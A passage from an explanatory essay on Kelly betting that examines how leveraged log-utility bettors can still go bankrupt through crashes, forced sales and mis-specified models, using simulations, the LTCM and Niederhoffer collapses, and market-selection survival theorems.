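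*On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) contains a more extreme example. A bet gains 15% with probability 0.95 and loses 95% with probability 0.05. Dividing the mean by the variance gives a stake of 1.65 times wealth, but the stake that maximises expected log wealth is 0.67. At 1.65, a single loss leaves the bettor with debts of 57% of his previous wealth. Hsieh and Barmish don't allow borrowing, so they cap the stake at 1. Even at that stake, growth is −1.7% per bet, compared with 4.0% at 0.67.

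In the example with 25% crashes, the best stake f stays below 4 however rare the crashes are. As f approaches 4, the denominator 1 − 0.25f approaches zero and the crash term falls without limit, so the slope turns negative before f reaches 4.

| Average time between crashes | Best stake | Wealth left after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.76 | 56% |
| 25 years | 2.71 | 32% |
| 100 years | 3.49 | 13% |
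| 1,000 years | 3.93 | 2% |
| 10,000 years | 3.99 | 0.2% |
| No crashes | 4.86 | less than nothing |

A log bettor protects a share of his wealth from a crash almost in proportion to how likely he thinks a crash is. For very rare crashes, that share is roughly 20λ, where λ is the number of crashes he expects per year. If he expects one every thousand years, he avoids bankruptcy, but a crash still takes 98% of his wealth.

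Liu, Longstaff and Pan (2002) prove in *Dynamic Asset Allocation With Event Risk* that, for log utility and the other power utilities, the best stake is always less than 1 divided by the largest possible fall. If a jump can take the price arbitrarily close to zero, the investor never borrows, and if it can also raise the price without limit, he never sells short. *On Merton's Optimal Portfolio Problem with Sporadic Bankruptcy for Isoelastic Utility* (2024) also shows that the investor never borrows to buy a share that can lose all its value at a random time.

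The depth of a possible crash can matter more than its frequency. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the risky asset has an average excess return of 7% and, apart from jumps, a volatility of 15%. A log investor stakes 3.11 times his wealth if there are no jumps, 2.98 times if the price falls by 20% once a century, and only 0.94 times if it falls by 90% once a century. The average return is the same in all three cases.

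They also fitted their model to American share prices. They found eight months from 1802 to 2000 in which the index fell by 20% or more, with an average fall of about 25%, so they assumed a 25% crash every 25 years. A log investor who allows for such crashes stakes 3.16 times his wealth, and one who ignores them stakes 4.40 times. The second investor is over the limit of 4, and by his own utility function he is as badly off as if he had no money.

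This probably overstates how often the index jumped, because an investor has time to sell during a bad month. But some of these falls were sudden. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by 22.6%. Anyone who began that day with leverage of more than 4.4 in the index and couldn't sell before the close was bankrupt.

Staying just under the limit is not much safer. Liu and colleagues describe an investor with leverage of 1.99 in an asset that can halve in price. The first crash takes nearly all his wealth. He then restores his leverage, and the next crash takes nearly all of what is left. His expected log wealth is still finite, but for some investors more cautious than he is, expected utility is minus infinity even though no single jump can bankrupt them.

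With several assets, the bettor can also choose which risks to take. *Portfolio choice with jumps* (2009) separates combinations of assets that are exposed to jumps from those that have only ordinary price fluctuations. If the bettor can trade continually, the 1/f limit applies only to exposure to jumps.

### A record with no crash in it

The bettor has to learn about crashes from a record that may not contain any. If crashes come once every ten years on average, a ten-year record has a 37% chance, e^(−1), of containing none. Suppose a plug-in bettor has a record with no crashes and estimates the drift and volatility between crashes perfectly, at 7% and 12%. He concludes that crashes don't happen and stakes 4.86 times his wealth.

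At first, the bettor who doesn't know about the crashes does better than one who does. In years without a crash, his wealth grows by 17% a year above interest, compared with 10% for the informed bettor. After ten such years he has 5.5 times his starting wealth, measured against cash, and the informed bettor has 2.7 times. Then the price drops by 25%. For every 100 of his own money, he had borrowed 386 and held 486 of the asset. The asset is now worth 365, which is less than he owes.

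The chance of at least one crash in his first ten years of betting is 63%. So about 23% of bettors who use ten-year records in this way would see no crash in their records and then go bankrupt within the next ten years, even though they estimated the drift and volatility between crashes correctly.

A Bayesian bettor can do better by treating the crash rate λ as unknown. As with the drift, he puts the mean of his belief into the formula. Suppose he starts with an exponential prior with a mean of 0.1, which carries as much weight as ten years of data. After T years without a crash, his estimate of λ is 1/(10 + T).

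| Years without a crash | Estimated crash rate | Stake | Wealth left after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 years | 1.76 | 56% |
| 10 | 1 in 20 years | 2.52 | 37% |
| 30 | 1 in 40 years | 3.04 | 24% |
| 90 | 1 in 100 years | 3.49 | 13% |

A long calm still raises his stake, as in the last section, but the stake never reaches 4. If the true rate is one crash every ten years, a stake of 2.52 lowers his long-run growth from 4.3% to 3.1%, and a stake of 3.04 lowers it to 0.3%.

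This protection works only if he knows how large a crash can be. If he is sure that the price can't fall by more than 25% at once, he may hold leverage of 3.49, and a 29% fall would then bankrupt him. A prior on the drift alone doesn't protect him from jumps, because the earlier lower bound on the Bayesian bettor's wealth holds only when the price path is continuous.

### When the bettor has to sell after the fall

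The formula for the best stake assumes that the bettor can trade at the new price right after the jump. If he can't, a fall that he would otherwise have survived may bankrupt him.

Suppose he has 100 of his own money and leverage of 4, so he borrows 300 and holds 400 of the asset. The price drops by 20%. His holding is now worth 320 and he has 20 left, which means that his leverage has jumped from 4 to 16. In general, a sudden fall of d changes leverage from f to

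f(1 − d)/(1 − fd).

At leverage of 16, a further fall of 6.25% wipes out the rest of his capital. Together, the two falls lower the price by 25%, which is the fall that bankrupts him at his original leverage of 4. His ruin therefore depends on the whole fall from his last trade before the jump to the prices at which he manages to sell.

At this point the lender can force a sale. A lender usually requires the borrower's own wealth to stay above some share of the position, and sells the asset if that wealth falls too low. If the share is 10%, the bettor needs at least 32 of his own wealth for a holding of 320, and he has only 20. Suppose the lender sells everything at an average of 7% below the price just after the jump. The sale brings in about 298 against a debt of 300, so the bettor still owes about 2.

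A lender can also force a sale long before the bettor is bankrupt. With a 25% requirement and leverage of 2.5, a sudden fall of 20% is enough to trigger a sale and leaves the bettor with half his wealth, while a fall of 40% would take everything. If the lender sells the whole position, the bettor misses any recovery until he can borrow again.

Even if no lender had forced him to sell, a Kelly bettor would have sold three quarters of his holding, 240 of 320, straight after the crash to bring his leverage from 16 back to 4. If other leveraged investors are selling too, they may push the price down further. The jump return J in the formula should therefore include the expected cost of selling, which lowers both the best stake and the leverage at which a crash bankrupts him.

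Liu and colleagues compare the risk of a jump to the risk of holding an asset the investor can't sell, because in both cases the investor has to keep the position while its value changes. They cite the events of 27 August 1998, after Russia had defaulted on its debt. Swap spreads (a gap between two kinds of interest rate) widened that day by more than twenty times their daily standard deviation. They say this led to the downfall of the hedge fund Long Term Capital Management and many other highly leveraged funds.

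An order to sell if the price falls below a certain level doesn't protect the bettor from a sudden fall, because the order goes through at the price after the fall. A put option, which gives its owner the right to sell at an agreed price, can help. Liu and colleagues suggest that puts could allow an investor to hold leverage above the limit, depending on what the puts cost. The bettor would have to buy them before the crash, which he would do only if he believed a crash was possible.

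### The argument that a log maximiser cannot go bankrupt

A sudden fall of 8% wipes out an investor at 12.5 times leverage, yet people often say that Kelly betting rules out bankruptcy. A trader's blog post, *Maximizing growth without risking bankruptcy* (2006), promises that a Kelly investor "will not be bankrupt in the interim" through short-term market fluctuations. A reader's comment below it quotes a recommendation of 12.5 times leverage for one strategy.

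Hakansson and Miller (1975) make a similar claim in *Compound-Return Mean-Variance Efficient Portfolios Never Risk Ruin*. They conclude that, at least over many periods, portfolios with the best trade-off between the mean and variance of average compound return "do not risk ruin" in either the short run or the long run.

For a log bettor, the argument goes like this:

1. The log of zero wealth is minus infinity, and the bettor counts debt as equally bad.
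2. If a stake has any positive probability of bankruptcy, its expected log wealth is therefore minus infinity.
3. The bettor can always hold cash instead, which has a finite expected log wealth.
4. He chooses the stake with the highest expected log wealth, using his own probabilities.
5. So he never chooses a stake that has a positive probability of bankruptcy by his own probabilities.
6. He gives a positive probability to every fall that can happen.
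7. So he never goes bankrupt.

The reasoning is valid, and the first three premises are hard to dispute. The second premise requires the good outcomes to have a finite expected log, which they do in all the models here. Liu and colleagues prove their limit on the stake in essentially this way.

Some bettors go wrong at step 4 by using μ/σ² as a shortcut when the returns don't fit the continuous model. In Hsieh and Barmish's example, the bettor knows that he may lose 95%, so a stake of 1.65 is a mistake he could avoid by maximising expected log wealth directly.

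Step 6 is the more serious weakness, because the bettor can go wrong there without miscalculating. The plug-in bettor with the crash-free record does maximise expected log wealth under his beliefs. But he assigns a 25% crash zero probability, so it adds nothing to the expectation, even if the log of his wealth after the crash would be minus infinity. The same is true of anyone who uses the continuous model, which assigns zero probability to every jump.

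*Multi-Asset Utility Maximization with Jump Signals* (2026) considers an investor who sometimes receives a warning before a jump. He has to limit his position even when he has received no warning if his model allows unannounced jumps, but if the model rules them out, he may take any position until a warning arrives. If that model is wrong and his leverage is high enough, an unannounced jump will bankrupt him.

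Using past returns directly, without fitting a model, doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a bettor chooses the stake f that would have given the highest average log growth over ten years of daily returns. He avoids any stake that would have bankrupted him on the worst day in the record, but he gives no probability to a larger fall. If daily returns are independent and their distribution doesn't change, the worst day of a twenty-year period is equally likely to fall in either half, so there is a 50% chance that the next ten years will include a worse day than any he has seen. That day bankrupts him only if the fall reaches 1/f.

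The bettor could satisfy step 6 by giving some probability to every possible fall, including falls of nearly 100%. Then he won't go bankrupt, but he also can't borrow. In the example with 25% crashes, limiting himself to leverage of 1 would lower his growth from 4.3% to 3.4% a year. The lower growth may be acceptable, but few people who recommend Kelly betting with high leverage have this version in mind.

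If he is right that no crash can exceed 25%, he can borrow without risking bankruptcy, but he may lose almost everything if he underestimates how often crashes happen. Suppose he expects one every thousand years, but they come every ten. He stakes 3.93 times his wealth, which grows by 16% a year above interest until the first crash leaves him with 1.9% of it. If that crash comes after ten years, he has less than a tenth of what he started with. He never goes bankrupt, but his long-run growth rate is −23% a year, so his wealth tends to zero.

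## Failures in simulated and real markets

How often Kelly bettors go bankrupt depends on how often large crashes happen, and real price records contain too few crashes to estimate how often they occur. Gerlach and colleagues therefore simulated prices with bubbles and crashes to compare a classical Kelly bettor, who ignores crashes, with one who knows how large they tend to be.

### Bubbles that end in crashes

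In their model, an asset has a "normal" price that grows by 7% a year. The market price wanders around it with a volatility of 17%, and cash earns nothing. Each day there is a 1% chance of a jump, which on average closes 30% of the gap between the logs of the two prices. If the market price is twice the normal price, an average jump is a crash of about 19%.

Between crashes, a price above normal rises faster the further it is from normal, and this extra growth is just enough to offset the crashes. At twice the normal price, the extra growth is about 0.2% a day. A price below normal does the reverse, sinking slowly until it jumps up.

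The classical bettor always stakes μ/σ², about 2.3 times his wealth. The crash-aware bettor knows the gap and the average size of a jump, but not when one will come. A bettor who plans for an average-sized jump should, by the model's equations, stake about 2.8 times his wealth at the normal price and about 1 times his wealth at twice that price.

Gerlach and colleagues also ran a version of each bettor with leverage limited to between −1 and 2. They say the classical stake falls within those limits, but their formula gives a stake above 2, and their tables show different results for the limited and unlimited versions. They simulated 10,000 price paths for each horizon.

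| Strategy | Bankrupt within 2 years | Bankrupt within 10 years | Yearly growth over 2 years | Yearly growth over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Kelly, no limit | 0.15% | 14.84% | 10.3% | 2.4% |
| Classical Kelly, limited | 0.02% | 10.62% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| Crash-aware, no limit | 0 | 1.25% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Crash-aware, limited | 0 | 1.25% | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Holding the asset | 0 | 0 | 7.0% | 7.0% |

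Over two years, the classical bettor grows faster than someone who holds the asset, and he almost never goes bankrupt. Over ten years, he does worse than the holder, and about one in seven unlimited classical bettors goes bankrupt. Cutting the stake from 2.3 to 2 prevents more than a quarter of those bankruptcies.

The results differ by horizon because large bubbles take years to build. At leverage of 2.3, a one-day fall of 43% bankrupts the bettor. An average crash is that large only if the price is more than six times normal, but a crash that closes 60% of the gap is large enough at 2.5 times normal. By the model's equations, a price one standard deviation above normal is a third above normal after two years and more than four times normal after ten.

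Those bubbles are enormous for an asset with the drift and volatility of the S&P 500, and Gerlach and colleagues say they have no empirical evidence for the jump sizes they chose. The ten-year figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often a real index investor would fail. The comparison also favours the crash-aware bettor, who knows the model that generated the prices but still sometimes goes bankrupt. A strict log maximiser who knew the true model would never go bankrupt, so these bankruptcies presumably come from approximations in calculating the stake.

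Both bettors in this comparison know the true drift and volatility, and neither makes an estimation error. The classical bettor fails because he uses the wrong model. In a separate test, Gerlach and colleagues gave the crash-aware bettor wrong values for one parameter at a time, with random errors whose typical size ranged from 0.1% of the true value to 100 times it. They did not repeat this test for the classical bettor.

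The crash-aware bettor's results held up until the typical error reached somewhere between 10% and 100%, and then collapsed. Errors in the expected return did the most damage, and without a leverage limit they caused many more bankruptcies. The margin for error is not wide for the expected return, though Gerlach and colleagues consider it comfortable. With ten years of prices and a volatility of 17%, the estimated return has a standard error of 5.4 percentage points, more than three quarters of the true drift.

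In a further test, the bettor did well with errors of up to 100% in the expected return if he got its sign right, and badly if he got the sign wrong. With ten years of data and the main simulation's drift, he would get the sign wrong about one time in ten.

A simulated bettor can also go bankrupt without any crashes. Ziemba and MacLean simulated 3,000 investors who each made 40 yearly decisions about how much to borrow to buy shares. The yearly returns followed a normal distribution, and the Kelly stake was 1.53 times wealth. At a stake of 1.6 times wealth, 5% above the Kelly stake, 30 of the 3,000 investors ended with almost nothing or in debt, compared with 816 at a stake of 2.4 times wealth.

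Most of the failures at a stake of 1.6 come from trading only once a year. Under the normal distribution, the chance of a loss large enough to bankrupt that investor is about 1 in 4,400 each year, or 0.9% over 40 years. Gerlach and colleagues' bettors trade daily, so an ordinary daily price move would have to be about 40 times its usual size to bankrupt them.

### When the borrowers move the price

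In both simulations, the bettors' actions do not affect prices. If many investors borrow to hold the same asset, their own selling can cause the crash. In *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility*, Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009) simulated ten funds that buy an asset when its price is below its fundamental value and hold cash otherwise. The other traders buy and sell almost at random, with a slight pull towards the fundamental value.

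Each fund's position is its wealth times the underpricing times an "aggression" number, which runs from 5 for the most cautious fund to 50 for the boldest. If the price is 10% too low, the most cautious fund holds half its wealth in the asset and the boldest holds five times its wealth. A bank lends the money and limits leverage. Outside investors move their savings towards funds with good recent returns.

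In calm times, the funds that borrow the most earn the most and attract the most new money, so they hold a growing share of all the funds' wealth. Average leverage rises even if no fund changes its rule. Eventually the price drops while many funds are at the bank's borrowing limit, and they all have to sell.

Forced sales are large compared with the fall that triggers them. A 1% fall in price makes a fund at a leverage limit of 10 sell about 9% of its position. The sale pushes the price down further and forces other funds to sell.

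Crashes in the simulation could occur without unusually bad news. The random traders often sold less just before a crash than at other times when little happened. Twice in one long run, a crash eliminated every fund except the two most cautious, which had aggression of 5 and 10. New funds with the original rules later replaced the failed ones, and leverage built up again.

These funds don't use the Kelly formula, but we can calculate the aggression it would give them. For funds too small to affect the price, it gives about 11 to 14 when the asset is underpriced by 10% to 30%. The two survivors were below that range, and the other eight funds were above it. The match is only rough, because large funds change the price behaviour that the calculation depends on.

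Thurner and colleagues also tested whether a fund earns more by borrowing more. They held nine funds to a maximum leverage of 3 and varied the limit for the tenth. Over 50 long simulations, the tenth fund earned more on average for its investors when its limit was above 3. A manager who borrows less than his rivals may therefore lose clients long before a crash shows that his caution was justified.

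Banks often lower the leverage limit when recent volatility is high and raise it when volatility is low. This is sensible for one bank lending to one fund. More funds failed in the simulation when every lender did this than when the limit was fixed, at least for maximum leverage between 7 and 15. The varying limit was never higher than the fixed one, but it fell just as prices were dropping and forced all the funds to sell at the same time.

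A Kelly bettor who divides by recent variance reacts in much the same way. Lv and Meister suggest, without a model or data, how this could spread through a market. Some investors sell options, which are in effect insurance against large price moves. Their selling lowers the price of that insurance, and with it the volatility that traders infer from option prices. The Kelly formula then gives a higher leverage, and the option sellers' profits encourage them to sell more. When borrowing becomes harder, the process reverses. Thurner and colleagues' simulation supports part of this idea, since lending rules tied to volatility made the simulated market less stable, but it contains neither options nor Kelly bettors.

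A change in who holds the money can also raise borrowing. *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (Datta and Sethi, 2023) models investors who disagree about how likely borrowers are to repay. Optimists lend, pessimists hold cash, and good times move wealth to the optimists. In one example, the lenders start with 48% of all wealth and have 69% after one good period or 44% after one bad one. Borrowers can therefore borrow more at a lower interest rate after a good period, even though nobody has become more optimistic.

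Datta and Sethi then assume that more lending makes repayment more likely and add random noise to the distribution of wealth. Their simulated economy switches erratically between long spells of high and low borrowing. The investors themselves never borrow, so they can't go bankrupt. If they have log utility, most of the wealth ends up with those whose beliefs are close to the truth, but this doesn't prevent the swings in borrowing.

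These models show that crowding can turn a small fall into a crash, but not how often this happens in real markets. The crash of October 1987 is one likely case. Some investors were using "portfolio insurance", a plan to sell index futures as the market fell. Lleo and Ziemba (2014) report in *How to Lose Money in Derivatives* that these investors could not sell fast enough, and that the futures fell by 29% in a day while the shares in the index fell by 22%. A leveraged Kelly bettor also sells after a fall, and would have competed with them for buyers.

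### Long-Term Capital Management

The best-known collapse of a leveraged fund was Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1998. John Meriwether, a celebrated bond trader, started LTCM in 1994 as a hedge fund, a private investment fund for rich people and institutions. According to MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, the economists Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes were among those who ran it. Merton had shown in 1980 how hard it is to estimate expected returns.

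LTCM mostly bought bonds it considered cheap and sold similar ones it considered expensive, expecting the price gap to close. The profit on each trade was small, so it borrowed heavily. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, by the US President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1999), gives LTCM's returns as about 40% in both 1995 and 1996 and slightly under 20% in 1997. At the end of 1997, LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors, which reduced its capital to $4.8 billion. It apparently kept its positions the same size, which would have raised its leverage by more than half.

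In August 1998, Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold risky assets to buy safe ones, and the gaps that LTCM had expected to close grew wider. LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month, which was 44% of its capital at the end of July but only about 1.4% of its assets. At the end of August it had more than $125 billion of assets, which was over 25 times its capital at the start of the year and about 54 times the $2.3 billion of capital it had left.

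The losses continued in September. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, puts the total at more than 90% of the fund's capital. Fourteen banks and securities firms then paid about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. LTCM had estimated that its 17 largest trading partners would lose between $3 billion and $5 billion if it defaulted, so without the rescue it would have been bankrupt in the strict sense.

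Leverage of 25 is a poor measure of LTCM's risk on its own, because about 80% of the positions on its balance sheet were in G7 government bonds and it had sold about as many securities as it had bought. LTCM maintained that its overall risk was similar to that of the S&P 500 held without borrowing. If the index's volatility is 16% a year, its monthly standard deviation is 4.6%, and LTCM's loss in August was more than nine times that.

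The President's Working Group traced the error to risk models estimated in calmer periods. The models also assumed that losses in different markets would rarely coincide and that the fund could sell quickly without moving prices. LTCM traded all over the world, but nearly everywhere it was betting that gaps in yield between risky and safe assets would narrow. Lleo and Ziemba give the example of emerging-market debt, whose extra yield over US government bonds rose from 3.3 percentage points in October 1997 to 6 in July 1998 and 17 in September.

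None of these accounts contains evidence that LTCM used the Kelly formula to choose its leverage. Merton was unlikely to use it, since Ziemba and MacLean list his 1974 paper with Samuelson among the criticisms of the rule. According to the Working Group, LTCM's managers set the limits themselves, using their own risk models.

The Kelly formula would not have prevented overbetting on LTCM. Suppose an investor at the end of 1997 had accepted the fund's claim that its volatility was 16%. The fund's average return over three years was about 33%, or 28% above an interest rate of 5%. The Kelly stake is then 0.28/0.0256, or about 11, so he would have put 11 times his wealth into a fund that already had leverage of about 25. Reducing the estimated return by two standard errors would still have left him with a stake of nearly 4. Allowing for sampling error does little good if the volatility estimate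 is badly wrong.

### Too large a bet or too few buyers?

Lleo and Ziemba say that LTCM bet more than the Kelly amount, and they blame nearly all such disasters on overbetting. But they don't calculate a Kelly stake for the fund, which would be difficult because it depends on how likely an event like August 1998 was. A log bettor who correctly expects a crash only once in several hundred years may choose a stake that loses more than 90% when it comes. The size of LTCM's loss therefore doesn't prove that it overbet. The timing is better evidence of overbetting, because an event that was nearly impossible according to LTCM's models happened in the fund's fifth year.

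Other accounts put more weight on LTCM's inability to sell. Some of its futures positions made up well over 10% of all outstanding contracts of that type, so it could not reduce them without moving the price against itself. As its condition worsened, its trading partners demanded more collateral, often valuing its positions at what they would fetch in a forced sale. Other funds had copied its trades and were trying to sell the same assets.

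*Inside Long Term Capital*, an episode of the podcast *Risk of Ruin*, tells the story of LTCM through Eric Rosenfeld, one of its partners. In this account, the fund failed when its broker, Bear Stearns, refused it further access to its positions and cash, leaving it unable to meet its lenders' demands. The positions eventually recovered, and the rescuers made a profit.

The recovery suggests that LTCM's trades weren't simply bad, but it is consistent with overbetting, because a bettor who can't hold a good position until it pays has bet too much on it. Lleo and Ziemba argue that the fund could have waited if its positions had been smaller, and they consider the $2.7 billion payout a pivotal mistake. If LTCM had kept that money in safe assets and lost the same $4.6 billion (their estimate), it would have had about $2.9 billion left instead of almost nothing. They concede that its managers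 might have used the extra money to make larger bets.

A stake that would be safe in an asset with many buyers can be far too large in one with few, because ruin depends on the prices at which a fund can actually sell. LTCM's lenders could have limited its stake, but GAO reports that weak credit controls at banks and brokers allowed it to become too large and too leveraged.

The trader Victor Niederhoffer's bankruptcy in October 1997 is a simpler case, because others made similar bets that week and survived. Niederhoffer had earned about 35% a year for 15 years. By Lleo and Ziemba's account, he then lost $50 million of his fund's $120 million on Thai shares and sold many put options on S&P 500 futures. He received about $4 to $6 for each put and would have to pay the buyers if the index, then around 950, fell below 830 by November.

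On Friday 24 October the index was at 976 and the puts cost $2.40. After a fall in Hong Kong, the futures dropped to 906 on Monday and 876 on Tuesday morning. The index was still above 830, but frightened investors were now paying about $16 for the same puts. Niederhoffer's broker closed his position that morning, and his fund went from $70 million to a debt of about $20 million. By the end of the week the index was back near 976, and the puts later expired worthless.

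His forecast was therefore right, but he went bankrupt because his position was too large for him to wait for it to come true. If he had held half as much, the same price moves would have left him with about $25 million. Lleo and Ziemba don't say how he chose the size, and there is no sign that he used the Kelly formula. "Victor", Ziemba and MacLean's example of an investor who cares only about expected wealth, is named after him.

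Investors who sold the equivalent puts on the index itself had to deposit much more money for each one, so they held smaller positions and most of them survived. Ziemba sold both kinds that autumn, and made money on the index puts but lost money on the futures puts. A neighbour of his lost $16 million in one account and $4 million in another because the two brokers gave him different amounts of time to close his position.

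## What the survival theorems prove

LTCM and Niederhoffer lost their money to people who were still trading afterwards. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) trace to economists of the 1950s and 1960s the idea that people who judge badly generally lose wealth in markets to people who judge well, until only good judgement affects prices. Several theorems now make versions of this idea precise, and in many of them the winner is a Kelly bettor. But the theorems concern long-run growth and shares of wealth, so they imply less about bankruptcy than one might expect.

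### A bettor who knows the probabilities

Breiman assumed that each bet is independent of the last and offers the same odds. Algoet and Cover drop both assumptions in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (1988). Their investor divides his money among several stocks at the start of each period. The returns can follow any random process, but he knows the true probabilities of the next returns given the past. He chooses the division with the highest expected log return.

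Algoet and Cover prove that no rival with the same information can keep getting ahead of a Kelly bettor by a factor that grows exponentially. If the market's statistical behaviour is also stable over time, the Kelly bettor's growth rate settles to a constant, and no strategy can achieve a higher one.

The proof follows the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's. On the 60% coin, the Kelly bettor multiplies his wealth by 1.2 after heads and 0.8 after tails, and a rival who stakes f multiplies his by 1 + f or 1 − f. The expected change in the ratio is

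0.6(1 + f)/1.2 + 0.4(1 − f)/0.8 = 1,

whatever the rival stakes. In general it is at most 1, so if the two start with equal wealth, the expected ratio never exceeds 1. The chance that the ratio is above n² after n periods is therefore at most 1/n². These chances have a finite sum, so with probability one the ratio exceeds n² only a finite number of times. A lead of n² adds only 2 log(n)/n per period to the rival's growth rate, and this tends to zero.

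The same reasoning shows that the rival has at most a 10% chance of ever being ten times as rich as the Kelly bettor. The ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's also converges to a finite value, so the Kelly bettor's share of their combined wealth doesn't fall to zero. But he can still lose most of his money, and if every stock loses value in the long run, his wealth tends to zero along with everyone else's.

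The Kelly bettor in this theorem can't go bankrupt by borrowing, because the model doesn't allow borrowing, and he can't overbet, because he knows the probabilities. A bettor who has to estimate the probabilities is one of his rivals, and the theorem limits how well a rival can do but not how badly.

### Learning without a model of the market

*Universal Portfolios* (Cover, 1996; first published in 1991) doesn't assume that anyone knows the probabilities, or even that they exist. Prices can move in any way, including crashes like those of 1929 and 1987. The aim is to do nearly as well as the best fixed mix of assets chosen with hindsight.

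Cover's method works like the fund of managers in the section on the Bayesian bettor, with the money spread evenly over all possible fixed mixes at the start. With two assets, the investor's wealth after n periods is roughly

√(2π/(nJ)) × the wealth of the best fixed mix,

where J measures how differently the two assets behave. The factor shrinks like 1/√n because only mixes within about 1/√n of the best one do nearly as well as it does, so only about that share of the starting money earns close to the best return. Each extra asset costs another factor of about 1/√n. These factors shrink too slowly to affect the long-run growth rate.

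On the coin, we can treat a bet on heads and a bet on tails as the two assets. Cover's investor is then the Bayesian bettor with α = β = 1. If 600 of 1,000 tosses land heads, J is 4.17 and the formula leaves him 26 times poorer than the best fixed mix, as we found earlier. (Cover's proof assumes that no asset becomes worthless in one period, but the formula works here too.)

The cost is small over an investor's lifetime. Suppose a share has an excess drift of 5% and a volatility of 30%, so the best mix is 56% in the share and 44% in cash. If returns match the drift exactly, Cover's investor has 90% as much money after 30 years as someone who kept to the best mix, and 48% as much after 300 years.

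Cover also shows that the order of the returns does not affect final wealth. A crash lasting many days therefore does no more harm than the same bad days scattered among good ones, but the investor still loses 99% of their wealth if every asset loses 99% of its value.

The guarantee depends on a ban on borrowing and short selling. Suppose instead that he spread his money evenly over leverages from 0 to 10 in a single asset, starting with an average leverage of 5. After the two good years in the section on rising runs, with returns of 20% a year and volatility of 10%, the most leveraged mixes would have grown enough to raise his average leverage to 7.1. A sudden fall of 15% would then bankrupt him.

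### When bettors win each other's money

In both theorems, the bettor takes prices as given. But in a market, bettors collectively set the prices, and one bettor's gain can be another's loss.

Suppose that each period ends in state A, with probability 0.6, or state B. For each state, traders can buy a claim that pays 1 if that state occurs. They all have log utility and save the same share of their wealth, so each trader divides his savings between the two claims in proportion to his own probabilities. Blume and Easley show that the price of a claim on A is the wealth-weighted average of the probabilities traders assign to A.

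When A occurs, a trader's share of total wealth is multiplied by the probability he assigns to A divided by the price. This is Bayes' rule with shares of wealth in place of probabilities. In the table, three traders start with equal wealth and A occurs in exactly 60% of periods.

| Periods | Share of trader who believes 50% | Share of trader who believes 60% | Share of trader who believes 80% | Price of A |
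|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.633 |
| 20 | 37% | 56% | 7% | 0.576 |
| 100 | 12% | 88% | 0.003% | 0.588 |
| 500 | 0.004% | 99.996% | less than one in a trillion | 0.600 |

Each period, a mistaken trader's log wealth falls behind the accurate trader's by the relative entropy of his beliefs, a measure of their distance from the truth. For true probabilities ρ and beliefs ρ′, relative entropy is the sum of ρ log(ρ/ρ′) over the states. It is 0.020 for the trader who believes 50% and 0.105 for the one who believes 80%.

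Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006) extended this result to traders who needn't have log utility. Each trader lives for ever and maximises the expected utility of his consumption, multiplying utility t periods ahead by β^t. A higher discount factor β means more patience. Markets are complete, which means that people can trade claims on every possible event, and total consumption stays within fixed bounds. Each trader has a survival index,

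log β − relative entropy of his beliefs,

and anyone whose index is below the highest vanishes.

To see why, suppose two traders buy claims on the same event. Each buys until the price is proportional to the product of his discount factor, his probability for the event and his marginal utility, which is the utility he would get from a little more consumption if the event happened. Because both face the same price, any difference in their patience or probabilities must be offset by a difference in their marginal utilities. By the law of large numbers, the log of the ratio of these marginal utilities grows at a rate proportional to the gap between the traders' indices. Since total consumption is bounded, this can happen only if the consumption of the trader with the lower index tends to zero. This happens whatever his attitude to risk, which affects only how much he consumes along the way.

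A more patient trader can outlast one with more accurate beliefs. Suppose an accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.95, and a trader who believes that A has a probability of 0.7 has a discount factor of 0.98. Their indices are −0.051 and −0.043. The mistaken trader has the higher index and therefore ends up with almost all the wealth, and the price of A settles at 0.7.

### Learners against learners

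A Bayesian whose prior covers the truth gets closer to it over time, so his average error tends to zero. If he is as patient as the others, he drives out anyone who sticks to a wrong belief. But he still falls behind a trader who knew the truth from the start, and with d unknown parameters, the gap in log wealth grows like (d/2) log t. For one parameter, this is the logarithmic loss from learning described earlier. On the 60% coin, the Bayesian with α = β = 1 has about 1/800 of the informed bettor's wealth after a million tosses.

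The number of parameters also affects which of two learners survives. Suppose one bettor knows that the tosses are independent and estimates a single chance of heads. Another allows for each toss to depend on the last, so he estimates separate chances after heads and after tails. Both start by treating every value of their unknown chances as equally likely. If 60% of 1,000 tosses land heads, both after heads and after tails, the second bettor ends up with one-thirteenth of the first's wealth. Both eventually learn the true chances, but the ratio of the first's wealth to the second's keeps growing in proportion to √t, where t is the number of tosses. The second's share of their combined wealth therefore tends to zero.

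He is hardly ruined, though. At even money, he has 1.7 million times his starting wealth.

*Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) studies traders who keep re-estimating a growth rate that changes over time. They all see a public signal that is partly informative about the rate, but they disagree about how informative it is. Only one trader survives in the long run. The survivor can be a trader who wrongly dismisses the signal as noise, while one who rightly thinks it informative but trusts it far too much vanishes.

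### When the accurate bettor loses

Blume and Easley's first model, from 1992, fixes the share of wealth that each trader saves, which makes attitudes to risk matter a great deal. Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection* that the market favours the trader whose share of wealth has the highest expected growth rate. If everyone saves the same share, a log bettor with correct beliefs has the best possible rule. A trader with correct beliefs and a different utility function may lose to someone whose beliefs are wrong.

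For example, suppose a log trader who believes that A has a probability of 0.8 owns nearly all the wealth, so the price of A is 0.8. A newcomer knows that the true probability is 0.6, but his utility is the square root of his wealth. B is underpriced, so he bets 64% of his wealth on it. This is overbetting, and his share of total wealth shrinks by about 1.4% per period. A log trader who knew the same probability would bet 40% on B, and his log share would grow by 0.105 per period.

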